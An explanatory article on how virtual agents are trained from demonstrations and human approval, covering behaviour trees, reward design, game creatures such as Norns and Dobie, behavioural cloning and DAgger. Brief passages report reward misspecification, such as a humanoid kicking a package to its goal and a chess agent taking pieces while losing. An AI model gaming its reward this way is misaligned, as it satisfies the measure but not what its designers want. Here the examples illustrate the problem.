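# Training Agents by Demonstration and Approval Instead of Programming Them

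## Programmed behaviour and trained behaviour

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Agents in virtual worlds include simulated pets, video-game characters and household robots that exist only in software. They range from the virtual pets of the 1990s to characters controlled by large language models. A programmer can write an agent's behaviour as rules, or a developer can train the agent using recordings of someone doing the task, signals about how well the agent's own attempts went, or both. Rules remain common where the situations are few and predictable, but developers mostly train agents that have to deal with people who can ask for anything.

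Suppose a person in a virtual house types "set a cup down near me" to the character in the room. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, uses a nearly identical request as an example of everyday behaviour that nobody knows how to score with a precise formula. Writing rules for this behaviour goes well at first.

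### The request as rules

The older way to write such behaviour is a finite-state machine: a set of states, each standing for one thing the agent can be doing, and a set of events that move the agent from one state to another. To make the agent bring the speaker a cup, a programmer might write six states: look for a cup, walk to it, grasp it, look for the speaker, walk to the speaker, let go. Seeing a cup moves the agent from the first state to the second, and coming within reach of it moves the agent to the third. If the agent can drop the cup on the way, the programmer also needs a transition from "walk to the speaker" back to "look for a cup". More transitions are needed in case the speaker wanders off or somebody else has already brought a cup. Ögren and Sprague (2022) point out in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* that the transitions sit inside the states, so whoever writes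 one state has to know about the others, and that N states allow N² possible transitions. Adding a seventh state to the six above raises the number of possible transitions from 36 to 49.

Game programmers met this difficulty before roboticists did. Grasping and walking are research problems for a real robot and trivial in a game, so game programmers were sooner in a position to pile up large numbers of behaviours. Their answer was the behaviour tree. Each node of the tree, when the node above calls it, returns one of three results: success, failure or running. The nodes at the tips either perform an action or check a condition. Of the nodes higher up, a *sequence* goes on to its next child only when the previous one has succeeded, and a *fallback* goes on to its next child only when the previous one has failed. The program calls the whole tree afresh from the top many times a second, and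 each such call is a "tick". A tree for the cup could look like this:

```
Fallback: get a cup to the speaker
    Condition: is a cup standing near the speaker?
    Sequence:
        Fallback: have a cup in hand
            Condition: is a cup in the agent's hand?
            Sequence: find a cup, walk to it, grasp it
        Walk to the speaker
        Put the cup down
```

If the cup slips, the condition "is a cup in the agent's hand?" returns failure at the next tick, and the agent goes back to fetching one, even though the programmer never wrote a transition from walking to fetching. If another character brings a cup in the meantime, the topmost condition returns success and the agent stops. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024) attributes this reactivity to the "running" result, which lets the program check the whole tree at every tick and interrupt an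 action when something of higher priority comes up.

Behaviour trees are no more powerful in principle than finite-state machines. A programmer can build either one to work like the other, as *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) explains, so the choice depends on which is easier to write and extend. According to *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026), both are current tools in robotics, and finite-state machines use less computation because they do work only when an event occurs.

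### Where the rules run out

The tree does not show how the agent gets from the typed sentence to this particular tree. It also does not define "near" in the seemingly simple condition at the top.

The first is a matter of quantity. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group recorded pairs of people in a virtual playroom, one making requests and the other carrying them out. The requests started from 24 basic prompts, such as asking the other player to bring something, and used a vocabulary of about 550 words, yet the 610,608 recorded episodes contained 320,144 different instructions. People also mistyped, and the researchers' correction table changes "bwd", "beed" and "bde" to "bed". It also changes "almirah" to "wardrobe" and "bird" to "duck", although the vocabulary also includes "parrot".

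A programmer could use a trained translator for this part of the job and keep the rest as rules. *VirtualHome* (2018) does this by representing household tasks as short programs made of atomic actions and training models to generate those programs from a description or a video. This handles the wording, but the programmer still has to define what each atomic action does, which presents a different kind of problem.

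Many results would satisfy the person who asked for the cup. It could go on the table at their elbow or on the floor by their chair, and its colour does not matter unless they mentioned one. Sometimes a result the speaker did not have in mind will do. In one of the playroom recordings, a player looks at a red toy aeroplane and asks the other to "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The other player finds a blue keyboard there and lifts that, and the episode counts as a success. The word "near" is similarly loose. Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example of a request to put a ball close to a box. Putting the ball inside the box would bring it as close as possible, but that is probably not what the speaker wants.

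The playroom researchers did try to define "near" in code. They programmed automatic tests for a handful of simple requests, and the test for "put an X near a Y" was whether an X came within one metre of a Y at any moment in two minutes. Human players, who got no feedback on their scores, passed it 65 per cent of the time. Some of the failures may have been plain mistakes, but the researchers attributed the shortfall on these tests partly to a mismatch between people's sense of having finished and the programmed definition. The rule is also too lenient in some cases. An agent that carried the ball past the box without stopping would pass, because the two need to be within a metre of each other only for a moment.

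A programmer can keep patching such a rule. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) describes this process. A test for "lift" has to specify exactly how high counts as lifted, and how that height should vary with the object. It is hard to see what a test would measure for a question like "what are you looking at right now". *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* concludes that a program to check success is impossible in the general case. The 65 per cent figure is limited evidence by itself, since a cleverer rule for "near" would surely do better than one metre. A stronger argument is that every relation, verb and kind of object needs the same treatment, and people can always combine them in requests the programmer did not foresee.

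### Policies, rewards and returns

The standard vocabulary for describing training comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) divide the world into the *agent*, which makes the decisions, and the *environment*, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step the agent receives an *observation* and selects an *action*. In the DeepMind playroom, the observation was a picture of the room from the agent's position plus any text, and the action was some combination of turning the view, pressing a movement key, grabbing or releasing, and producing a word. The agent acted 15 times a second. An *episode* is one run from start to reset, which lasted at most two minutes in the playroom.

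The *policy* is the rule that turns everything the agent has observed so far into its next action. It usually gives each possible action a probability, such as 0.7 for grabbing and 0.2 for stepping forward. The behaviour tree above is also a policy, written by a person.

After each action the environment also delivers a *reward*, a single number. What reinforcement learning tries to increase is the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

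G₀ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ is the reward after the second, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent picks up the cup (reward 0), knocks over a vase on its way to the speaker (−1) and sets the cup down beside them (+10). The return from the start is 0 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 7.2. Working backwards gives the same answer, because each return equals the next reward plus γ times the return after it. The return is 10 at the last step, then −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, then 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Walking round the vase would take one more step but avoid the −1, giving a slightly higher return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

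*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* also used a discount rate of 0.9. At 15 actions a second, delaying a reward by one second cuts its weight to about a fifth. Presumably that was tolerable because the agent there received some reward at every step, not only at the end of the task.

In most current work the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants called weights. Its inputs are numbers, here the colours of the pixels and a code for each word. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple operation such as replacing negative values with zero. The final output is a probability for each action. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a numerical measure of error. A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to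 the right action. If the right action is grabbing and the network gives it probability 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The training program uses calculus to find which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. The probability rises to perhaps 0.12 and the loss falls to 2.1. The program then goes on to the next example, and repeats this millions of times. Reinforcement learning adjusts weights in the same way, but it has no right answers to use, so it raises the probability of actions that led to a higher return than expected. The main agent that Abramson and colleagues trained had 71 million weights, none of them chosen by a person.

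### Code, examples and judgements

A person can specify the cup behaviour through code, examples or judgements, and each requires a different ability. Writing code requires stating what to do in every case. Giving examples requires being able to do the task. A player sets down cups while the computer records the screen and the key presses, and behavioural cloning then trains a policy to predict the key presses from the screen. Judging requires only being able to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Hardly anyone could define "near" to the centimetre, but most people can put a cup near a friend and can tell whether somebody else has done so. Since people cannot watch every attempt in a long training run, developers usually train a second network, a reward model, to predict the judges' decisions. DeepMind's Playhouse agents, described in Abramson and colleagues' paper, learned first from examples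 and then from judgements. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes a later DeepMind project to train agents to follow free-form instructions in many virtual worlds, including commercial video games.

Reinforcement learning does not by itself remove the need to write code, because something has to supply the reward. Often a programmer writes a function that computes it, such as one that gives +10 when a cup comes to rest within a metre of the speaker and −1 for each thing the agent knocks over. The programmer no longer has to spell out how to walk or grasp. Sutton and Barto describe the reward as a way to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. But the programmer has still written a program, which now specifies the aim instead of the behaviour, and its one-metre rule has the same faults as before. The sizes of the rewards also matter. If the programmer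 lowers the penalty for knocking over the vase from 1 to 0.5, the clumsy route returns 7.65 and the careful one 7.29, so training now favours knocking the vase over.

Sutton and Barto warn that a chess agent rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game. Something similar happened in *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design. A simulated humanoid was supposed to push a package to its destination, but with the reward that human designers had written, it kicked or threw the package there. People mostly find such faults by training the agent and watching what it does. All eight research teams who described their methods for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the learned driving satisfied them. Even then, the function suits the situations its designers had in mind. Because the same function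 can lead to bad behaviour on terrain the designer never considered, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treating a written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

Language models can now write the reward code, sometimes better than people do. On a set of robot-manipulation tasks, rewards written by both systems that *RDA* compares led to higher success rates than human-designed ones. The older system, Eureka, revises its code using only statistics about the reward, and its humanoid also kicked and threw the package. The newer system produced the smooth push, and *RDA* attributes Eureka's failures partly to the lack of any visual check of the behaviour. If that is right, the improvement came from adding a judgement of the behaviour to the code. For people who still write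 rewards themselves, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) offers a guided procedure for avoiding redundant terms, rewards that an agent can collect without doing the task, and weights that contradict the designer's preferences.

The most direct evidence about household requests comes from Abramson and colleagues, who trained one set of agents on the programmed tests for tasks such as "put X next to Y". Those agents did well on the tests but scored poorly when people judged them on requests taken from real interactions. The researchers attribute the poor scores to the agents' failure to generalise to the variety of things people ask for. An agent rewarded according to human judgements did much better in the same comparison.

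Giving up rules makes an agent's behaviour harder to explain, however. Ögren and Sprague describe a robot whose operator sees it moving towards an object and can read the reason from its behaviour tree, branch by branch. The robot is moving to get near the object so that it can grip it and bring it to the goal. A trained agent may carry a cup to the speaker's side every time, but an operator who inspects it finds 71 million unlabelled numbers. This leaves two questions that someone who wrote a behaviour tree could already answer. The first is how training on recordings and approval produced the behaviour. The second is what the behaviour reveals about the system, including whether an agent that reliably brings cups has the goal of bringing them, or any internal record of where the cup is.

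## Early virtual creatures taught by example, praise and punishment

In some of the earliest trainable agents, designers decided what parts the agent's mind would have and what each part could hold, and training supplied the contents. This design fell between a behaviour tree and a network of unlabelled weights. Examples are the pets and giant animals in the computer games *Creatures* (1996) and *Black & White* (2001), respectively, and an animated dog from the MIT Media Lab (2002). People taught all of them by watching their behaviour and rewarding or punishing it.

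### Creatures

*Creatures* (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996) describes a game in which the player raises small furry animals called Norns in a world of food, toys and lifts. The player can use a hand-shaped mouse pointer to attract a Norn's attention, stroke it as a reward or slap it as a punishment.

Each Norn has a neural network of about 1,000 neurons, or 952 by Zucconi's count in an article on the game's AI. The neurons are divided into nine groups, which the designers called lobes, and joined by about 5,000 connections. The designers fixed in advance what each neuron for a sense, a drive or an action stands for. For instance, if a toy is in the Norn's line of sight, the program switches on the neuron for "toy" without using an image.

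A Norn acts by choosing an object and a verb. For each kind of object, one lobe adds up signals from what the Norn can see and hear and from any noun the player has just typed. The Norn attends to the kind with the highest total. The decision lobe has 16 neurons, and each of the dozen or so in use stands for one action, such as pushing, approaching or sleeping. The program runs a ready-made script for whichever action neuron is strongest. A Norn eats food by pushing it.

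The concept lobe, which has 640 neurons, lies between the senses and the actions. Each neuron takes input from up to four of the roughly 128 sensory neurons and fires only when all of its inputs are firing. One might combine "hungry", "food" and "it is near me". The designers could not provide a neuron for every combination, because there are about 11 million, so concept neurons start with random connections. A connection weakens over time unless rewards keep restoring it, and when its strength reaches zero it detaches and reattaches elsewhere.

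Most of the learning takes place in the connections from concept neurons to action neurons, some of which encourage an action while others discourage it. The learning rule is Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that a connection between two cells grows stronger when both are active together. In *Creatures*, joint activity only makes a connection susceptible to change, and a simulated chemical then changes it. A chemical called Reward strengthens the encouraging connections, and one called Punishment strengthens the discouraging ones. In simplified form:

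change in weight = susceptibility × amount of Reward or Punishment

Susceptibility fades with time, so the most recent action gets most of the credit. Suppose susceptibility halves every second, and a Norn pushed a toy eight seconds ago and some food two seconds ago. If Reward arrives now, the connection that led the Norn to push the food has a susceptibility of ¼ and the one that led it to push the toy has 1/256, so the food connection changes 64 times as much.

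Reward and Punishment themselves come from changes in the Norn's drives, such as hunger, pain and tiredness. Each drive is a chemical too, and two reactions connect it to learning:

drive raiser → drive + Punishment

drive reducer + drive → Reward

Food releases a hunger reducer, which reacts with a Norn's hunger to produce Reward. A full Norn has no hunger for the reducer to react with, so eating produces no Reward. Norns therefore learn to eat only when hungry, although no programmer wrote that rule. A slap presumably works through the same reactions, by raising a drive such as pain.

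Every connection in a Norn's brain has two weights, so that one bad experience discourages the Norn immediately but not permanently. The short-term weight jumps after a punishment, then drifts back towards the long-term weight, which rises slightly in the meantime. If a slap takes a discouraging connection from 0.2 to 0.8, the connection might settle at 0.25. Several slaps in the same situation would raise it much further.

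A Norn can also apply what it has learned to things it has never met. Grand and colleagues give the example of a big green thing with staring eyes. A Norn that has seen nothing quite like it may still have concept neurons for "big and green" and for "staring eyes", and the connections of those neurons store what it learned from past encounters.

Players would soon tire of correcting every action, so the designers gave each Norn 19 instincts, which Zucconi lists. Eleven reward it for obeying the verb the player types, and others reward it for eating when hungry or resting when tired. An instinct is a lesson that the program runs through the learning rule while the Norn sleeps. It is stored in the same adjustable weights as everything else the Norn learns, so later experience can in principle outweigh it.

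### The clicker-trained dog

A Norn's learning rule credits whatever the Norn was doing shortly before the reward. Dobie, a virtual dog from the MIT Media Lab, also takes into account what the person giving the reward probably meant. *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters* (Blumberg, 2002) presented Dobie, and a patent application with the same title explains how the dog works. The trainer speaks into a microphone and uses a gamepad to move two virtual hands. The left holds a clicker, and the right can scratch the dog's head or lead it around by the nose.

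In clicker training for real dogs, the trainer first follows each click with food until the dog expects food after a click. The trainer then clicks at the moment the dog does something desirable. The click marks the exact behaviour that earned the treat, even if the treat takes a few seconds to arrive. The trainer adds a spoken command last, saying it just as the dog begins an action it already performs often.

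Textbook reinforcement learning is too slow for this kind of training. Q-learning, a well-known method, keeps a table with a row for every state of the world and a column for every action. Each entry estimates how much reward will eventually follow from taking that action in that state, and the program improves the estimates by trying every action in every state many times. With only ten yes-or-no facts about the world and 20 actions, the table has 1,024 × 20 = 20,480 entries. Dobie's designers wanted it to learn from about as many examples as a dog needs, and they report that it typically took fewer than a dozen. A fixed table would also need a row for "the trainer has said 'sit'", but Dobie starts out unable to recognise that sound.

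Instead of the table, Dobie has a collection of *action tuples*. Each tuple contains an action, a context and a value, which is an estimate of how rewarding the action is in that context. The contexts come from a *percept tree*, a hierarchy of detectors ranging from general ("any speech") to specific (a particular word). Dobie starts with general tuples such as "sit, in any context" and chooses those with higher values more often.

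Suppose Dobie sits ten times. Five of those times, the trainer says "sit" and then clicks. The other five times, the trainer does neither. Sitting was rewarded half the time overall but every time the trainer said the word, which justifies adding a more specific tuple, "sit, on hearing this sound". The program learns the sound from the same events. When a reward follows a sound, the program adds that sound to its model of the command as a good example. When no reward follows, it leaves the model unchanged. It therefore builds few models of sounds unrelated to reward.

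The trainer sees only the dog's body, so a click can easily reach the wrong tuple. The designers' solution, *delegated credit assignment*, builds a simple guess about the trainer's intentions into the program. If the program has already switched from sitting to standing up while the dog on the screen is still sitting, a click goes to sitting. If Dobie starts to sit unprompted and hears "sit" a moment later, a click goes to the tuple for sitting on command, although the general tuple was running. Anyone who trains an agent on human approval has to make some guess of this kind about what the trainer intends.

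Luring depends on it too. The trainer moves the virtual hand, and Dobie follows it with its nose, which brings the dog into a new position. Dobie is only following the hand, but if it ends up lying down and already has a "lie down" action, the program credits that action. If the movement is new, the program can turn the path the body took into a new action. Shaping refines an action Dobie already has. The trainer rewards closer and closer approximations to the desired form, and the program keeps track of which form brings the most reward.

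These shortcuts have drawbacks. The return described earlier passes credit back along a whole chain of actions, but Dobie credits only what happened around the time of the reward. The patent application argues that animals mostly learn this way too and that a virtual pet doesn't need to find the best long sequence. A trainer who wanted a long sequence would have to reward the steps along the way. The guess about intentions can also be wrong. If someone wanted to teach Dobie to follow a hand down to the floor, the clicks would strengthen lying down instead.

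### Black & White

In *Black & White*, the player is a god who must win villagers' worship with the help of a giant animal called the creature. *Artificial Intelligence in Games* (Wexler, 2002) describes the creature's mind, drawing on an account by Richard Evans, who led the game's AI development. The design uses a different representation for each kind of knowledge, an idea borrowed from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

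The creature's *beliefs* about individual objects are lists of attributes and values. One list records how much things obstruct walking, with 1.0 for a fence, 0.5 for a shallow river and 0.1 for a rock. Its *opinions* about kinds of object are decision trees. An opinion might be about which things are good to eat or which towns are good to attack.

Its *desires* are perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network, with a single layer of weights. Suppose hunger has two inputs, lack of energy (value 0.7, weight 0.8) and the sight of food (value 0.5, weight 0.4). Hunger is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.76. If training lowers the second weight to 0.1, hunger falls to 0.61, below a desire to play of 0.7, and the creature becomes less greedy even though its opinions about food haven't changed.

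The creature learns from more than stroking and slapping. When the player orders an attack on a certain kind of villager, the creature treats the order as a sign that such attacks are good and may later make them unprompted. It also copies villagers, other creatures and the player, and it keeps a model of the player's personality and uses it to work out what would please them. It learns from the results of its own actions too. For example, a hungry creature may bite a fence, find that this does little for its hunger, and learn that fences are poor food.

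According to Game Developer, the program recorded the player's reaction each time the creature did something, and built decision trees from these records to predict the next reaction. Wexler reproduces an example with nine attacks on towns:

| Allegiance | Defence | Tribe | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Weak | Celtic | −1.0 |
| Enemy | Weak | Celtic | +0.4 |
| Friendly | Strong | Norse | −1.0 |
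| Enemy | Strong | Norse | −0.2 |
| Friendly | Medium | Greek | −1.0 |
| Enemy | Medium | Greek | +0.2 |
| Enemy | Strong | Greek | −0.4 |
| Enemy | Medium | Aztec | 0.0 |
| Friendly | Weak | Aztec | −1.0 |

To build the tree, the program looks for the attribute that best divides the attacks into groups with similar feedback. Evans based the procedure on ID3, an algorithm by Ross Quinlan, which measures how mixed a group is by its entropy:

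H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the group in each category, and the sum runs over the categories. A group with only one category has an entropy of 0, and an even mixture of two has an entropy of 1. ID3 needs categories, so suppose we count −1.0 as "furious" and everything else as "milder". Four of the nine reactions are furious and five are milder, so the entropy at the start is

−(4/9) log₂(4/9) − (5/9) log₂(5/9) = 0.99

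Splitting by allegiance puts all the furious reactions in the friendly group and all the milder ones in the enemy group. Both groups have an entropy of 0, so the split removes all of the original 0.99. Splitting by defence gives three groups of three, each mixed two to one with an entropy of 0.92, so it removes only 0.07. Splitting by tribe removes 0.02. Allegiance therefore goes at the top of the tree, as in Wexler's version.

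The friendly branch needs no further splits, because the answer there is always "don't attack". Wexler's tree next splits the enemy branch on defence. The creature attacks weak towns and leaves strong ones alone. For towns of medium strength, the tree splits on tribe, since the player gave +0.2 for the Greek town and 0.0 for the Aztec one. The creature will now treat Greeks and Aztecs differently after only one attack on each. Learning this fast suits a game, because players don't want to repeat a lesson many times, but the player may have had no view about Aztecs.

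The result also depends on how the designer sorts the feedback. The tips of Wexler's tree say "yes" or "no", so it would be natural to sort the reactions into positive ones and the rest. The table shows how much entropy each split removes under the two schemes:

| Split by | Furious or milder | Positive or not |
|---|---|---|
| Allegiance | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Defence | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Tribe | 0.02 | 0.24 |

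Under the second scheme, tribe ranks first by a small margin. The player never praised an attack on a Norse or Aztec town, so a creature using a tree with tribe at the top leaves all such towns alone. With allegiance at the top, the same nine slaps and strokes lead it to attack a weakly defended enemy Aztec town. Tribe does well partly because it divides the nine events into four small groups, which can easily be uniform by chance. Lecture notes from the University of Liverpool explain that a tree with badly chosen splits can fit the examples it was built from but fail on new ones.

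Peter Molyneux, who headed the studio that made the game, later told GameSpot he was proud of its ambition but thought parts of it were flawed, including the creature's learning system.

### Readable contents and fixed limits

A programmer can look at the creature's decision tree to see why it spared a town. In a Norn, the programmer can trace a strong connection from "hungry, food, near" to "push". Dobie's designers had a display that showed its action tuples alongside its behaviour. These creatures can be inspected this way because people chose the form in which they would store what they learned before training them, and named the attributes, drives and actions.

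The same choices limit what training can do. Suppose a *Black & White* player slaps the creature for attacking towns at night and strokes it for attacking them by day. If time of day is not among the attributes, the program records identical attacks with contradictory feedback, and more feedback will not help until somebody adds the attribute. The creature also looks up a single action for each desire, so it cannot learn a plan with several steps. The rules for wiring a Norn's brain allow each concept neuron only one drive, so no concept neuron can represent being both hungry and bored. A Norn also attends to one object at a time, so it cannot represent one object acting on another.

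Some of these limits are tighter than others. Dobie can learn sounds and movements that its designers never listed, but each must fit into a tuple. A Norn's genes specify its lobes and chemistry, and these genes mutate when Norns breed, so later generations can have structures that nobody designed. The Norns' designers left out a chemical control of arousal, for example, and waited to see whether one would evolve. During its own life, however, a Norn can learn only with the lobes it has.

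Players saw none of this machinery, and behaviour alone can make a virtual pet seem to have learned more than it has. According to the patent application, many people overestimated how much the 1990s virtual pet Dogz learned, partly because it reacted immediately, and with visible emotion, to whatever happened to it. Grand and colleagues saw Norns apparently cooperating over a ball, and chases that looked like the result of "unrequited love". They found it very hard to tell how much of this was genuine and how much the observer was reading into it.

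According to Zucconi's lists, a Norn has a neuron for Norns in general, and others for whether the Norn it is looking at is its parent, child or sibling, or is of the opposite sex. It has none for a particular Norn outside its family. A Norn can therefore learn to chase Norns of the opposite sex, but it has no way to form a lasting attachment to one of them.

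## Learning by copying demonstrations

Players of *Creatures* had to wait until a Norn happened to do something worth rewarding. Showing an agent what to do is often quicker. The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the method to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964.

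The loss is the same negative logarithm as before, with the demonstrator's action as the right one, averaged over all the moments in a recording:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ)

Here N is the number of recorded moments, oᵢ is the observation at moment i, aᵢ is the action the demonstrator took, and θ stands for the network's weights. Suppose a recording has three moments and the network gives the demonstrator's actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 2.30, so their average, L, is 0.88, and training mostly adjusts the weights to raise the third probability.

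A recording can convey things that nobody knows how to write down. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup. But demonstrators don't always do the same thing. If half of them walk round a table to the left and half to the right, the loss above leads the network to give each direction a probability of about 0.5, and the agent gets round one way or the other. A network that outputs a single direction and learns by minimising squared error does worse, because its error is lowest when it outputs the average of left and right, which leads straight into the table.

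### Copying an action and reproducing its result

Psychologists distinguish imitation, which copies a demonstrator's movements, from emulation, which reproduces the result by whatever means. In a 1987 study by Michael Tomasello and colleagues, young chimpanzees watched a demonstrator use a tool to get food. They learned that the tool could get food but did not copy how the demonstrator handled it, which Tomasello later explained as emulation. Experimenters can test for emulation with a "ghost" demonstration, in which thin fishing line moves the apparatus without anyone touching it. An animal that then works the apparatus has learned from the objects alone.

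Behavioural cloning is imitation in this sense, because its loss compares key presses and doesn't measure where the cup ends up. An agent that matches the demonstrator except for letting go of the cup slightly too early can still have a very low loss, whereas an agent that delivers the cup by a different route has a high one. Copying the actions would be enough if every room were identical to the recorded one. In a new room, the agent succeeds only if the network has learned how the demonstrator's key presses depended on the positions of the cup and the speaker.

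Copying actions also requires a body like the demonstrator's. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, point out that a slow robot cannot copy the actions of a fast one. The methods they survey use only recordings of states, such as video or limb positions, so the learner must find its own actions. This is closer to emulation, although many of the methods still try to match the whole sequence of states, not only the final one.

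### How errors compound

Suppose a cloned policy chooses the wrong action once in every thousand recorded moments. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell showed in 2010 that such a policy can average as many as 10 mistakes per attempt on a 100-step task, whereas the same error rate at every step would give 0.1.

The difference arises because the error rate of one in a thousand applies to situations the demonstrator got into. After its first mistake, the agent may be somewhere the demonstrator never went, such as wedged between a chair and the wall. It has no examples of what to do there, so it may make another mistake, which can take it even further from the recordings.

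To find the worst case, let T be the number of steps and ε the average error rate on the demonstrator's situations. Assume that after one mistake the agent gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T errors, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expected total is roughly

ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

which is about 5 when ε is 0.001 and T is 100. It is worse if all the mistakes come at the start. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps is compatible with a 0.1 chance of a mistake at the first step and no chance at the others. That mistake would cost all 100 steps, so the expected total is

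εT × T = εT² = 10

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) limits how much worse a cloned policy can do than its demonstrator. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the policy's total loss over T steps is at most εT² higher than the demonstrator's, where ε is the policy's average error rate in the situations the demonstrator encounters. Some tasks reach this limit, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the extra loss.

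The guarantee improves if the policy has also learned what to do in the situations it gets into itself. Let ε now be the error rate in those situations. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine that the demonstrator controls all 100 steps and then hands them over to the agent one at a time. Each handover adds at most u times the chance that the agent chooses differently at that step, so all of them together add at most

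uTε = 0.1u

If the demonstrator can recover from any slip within three steps, u is about 3 and the expected cost is at most 0.3. If one slip can ruin the attempt, for instance by locking the agent out of the room, u can be as large as 100 and the limit on expected cost is 10 again. It may also be harder to get ε down to 0.001 in this case, because an agent that makes mistakes gets into more varied situations than a skilled person does.

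### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' method for teaching a policy about its own situations is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the demonstrator doing the task, and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Let the policy control the agent, and save every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add these situations and answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
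5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then keep whichever policy does best in a test.

In step 2, the demonstrator can also take some of the actions. This is useful in early rounds, when a bad policy would otherwise spend its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that karts can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. Plain behavioural cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the person's laps were similar and rarely included a recovery from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of about 1,000 images each, and never did after 15.

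They also tested it on Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned Mario sometimes got stuck against one because the recordings contained no example of getting free. DAgger's later rounds included many such moments, each paired with the action the planner would take. With DAgger, Mario travelled about 3,000 of the roughly 4,200 units per stage.

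Step 3 of DAgger is difficult because, as *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) notes, it needs an expert who can give an action for any situation, not only one who can make recordings. In the DeepMind playroom, a person would have to watch an agent act and say, 15 times a second, which keys they would press instead. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) gives one reason people find it hard to supply corrections, which is that the machine can start to oscillate when control switches back and forth between a person and a policy. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the person watches, takes over when the agent gets into an unsafe situation, and hands back control once it is safe. Step 3 is much easier when the expert is a program that can answer at any time. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the method to agents built on language models, with a teacher policy giving an action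 for each state the student reaches.

### Newer results on compounding errors

The εT² limit takes the error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead studied how quickly a policy improves as the number of demonstrations grows, and found that under certain conditions this rate doesn't depend on the length of the task.

Their argument depends on the logarithm in the loss. Adding the logarithms of several probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, and the product of the probabilities of all the actions in a demonstration is the probability that the policy would make the same choices throughout. Minimising the loss therefore makes whole demonstrations likely, which limits the chance that the policy ever departs from the demonstrator. Until the first departure, the two are in the same situations, so recordings of the demonstrator alone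 are enough to estimate that chance. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, the resulting guarantee is

shortfall in reward ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward an episode can give, |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and a single reward of 1 for delivering the cup, 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1. T doesn't appear in the formula. If the agent can earn reward at every step, R grows with T, but the shortfall then grows in proportion to T and not to T².

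This is consistent with the earlier result. A policy with a given error rate can still do as badly as the εT² bound allows, but under these conditions the error rate per step falls as the demonstrations get longer. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the clones worse. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under the same conditions, DAgger cannot in general do better than cloning.

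The conditions are demanding, however. The demonstrator's own policy must be among the candidates, and this condition fails if the person can see or feel something the agent cannot. The policy must also use the same weights at every step, as most networks do. Foster and colleagues expect cloning to be unstable in practice and expect that DAgger often helps, for reasons their assumptions are too coarse to capture.

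One such reason may be that demonstrators make mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied a demonstrator who takes a wrong action some fraction η of the time, and a learner that must do as well as that demonstrator would without the mistakes. From recordings alone, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − η) raised to the power T + 2, where T is the number of steps in the task. If η is 0.05, this factor is about 190 for a task of 100 steps and about 32,000 for one of 200. This is partly because, at that error rate, only 0.6 per cent of 100-step recordings would be free of mistakes. If the learner can ask the same error-prone demonstrator what to do in situations the learner reaches itself, the number grows only with the square of T, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the number needed.

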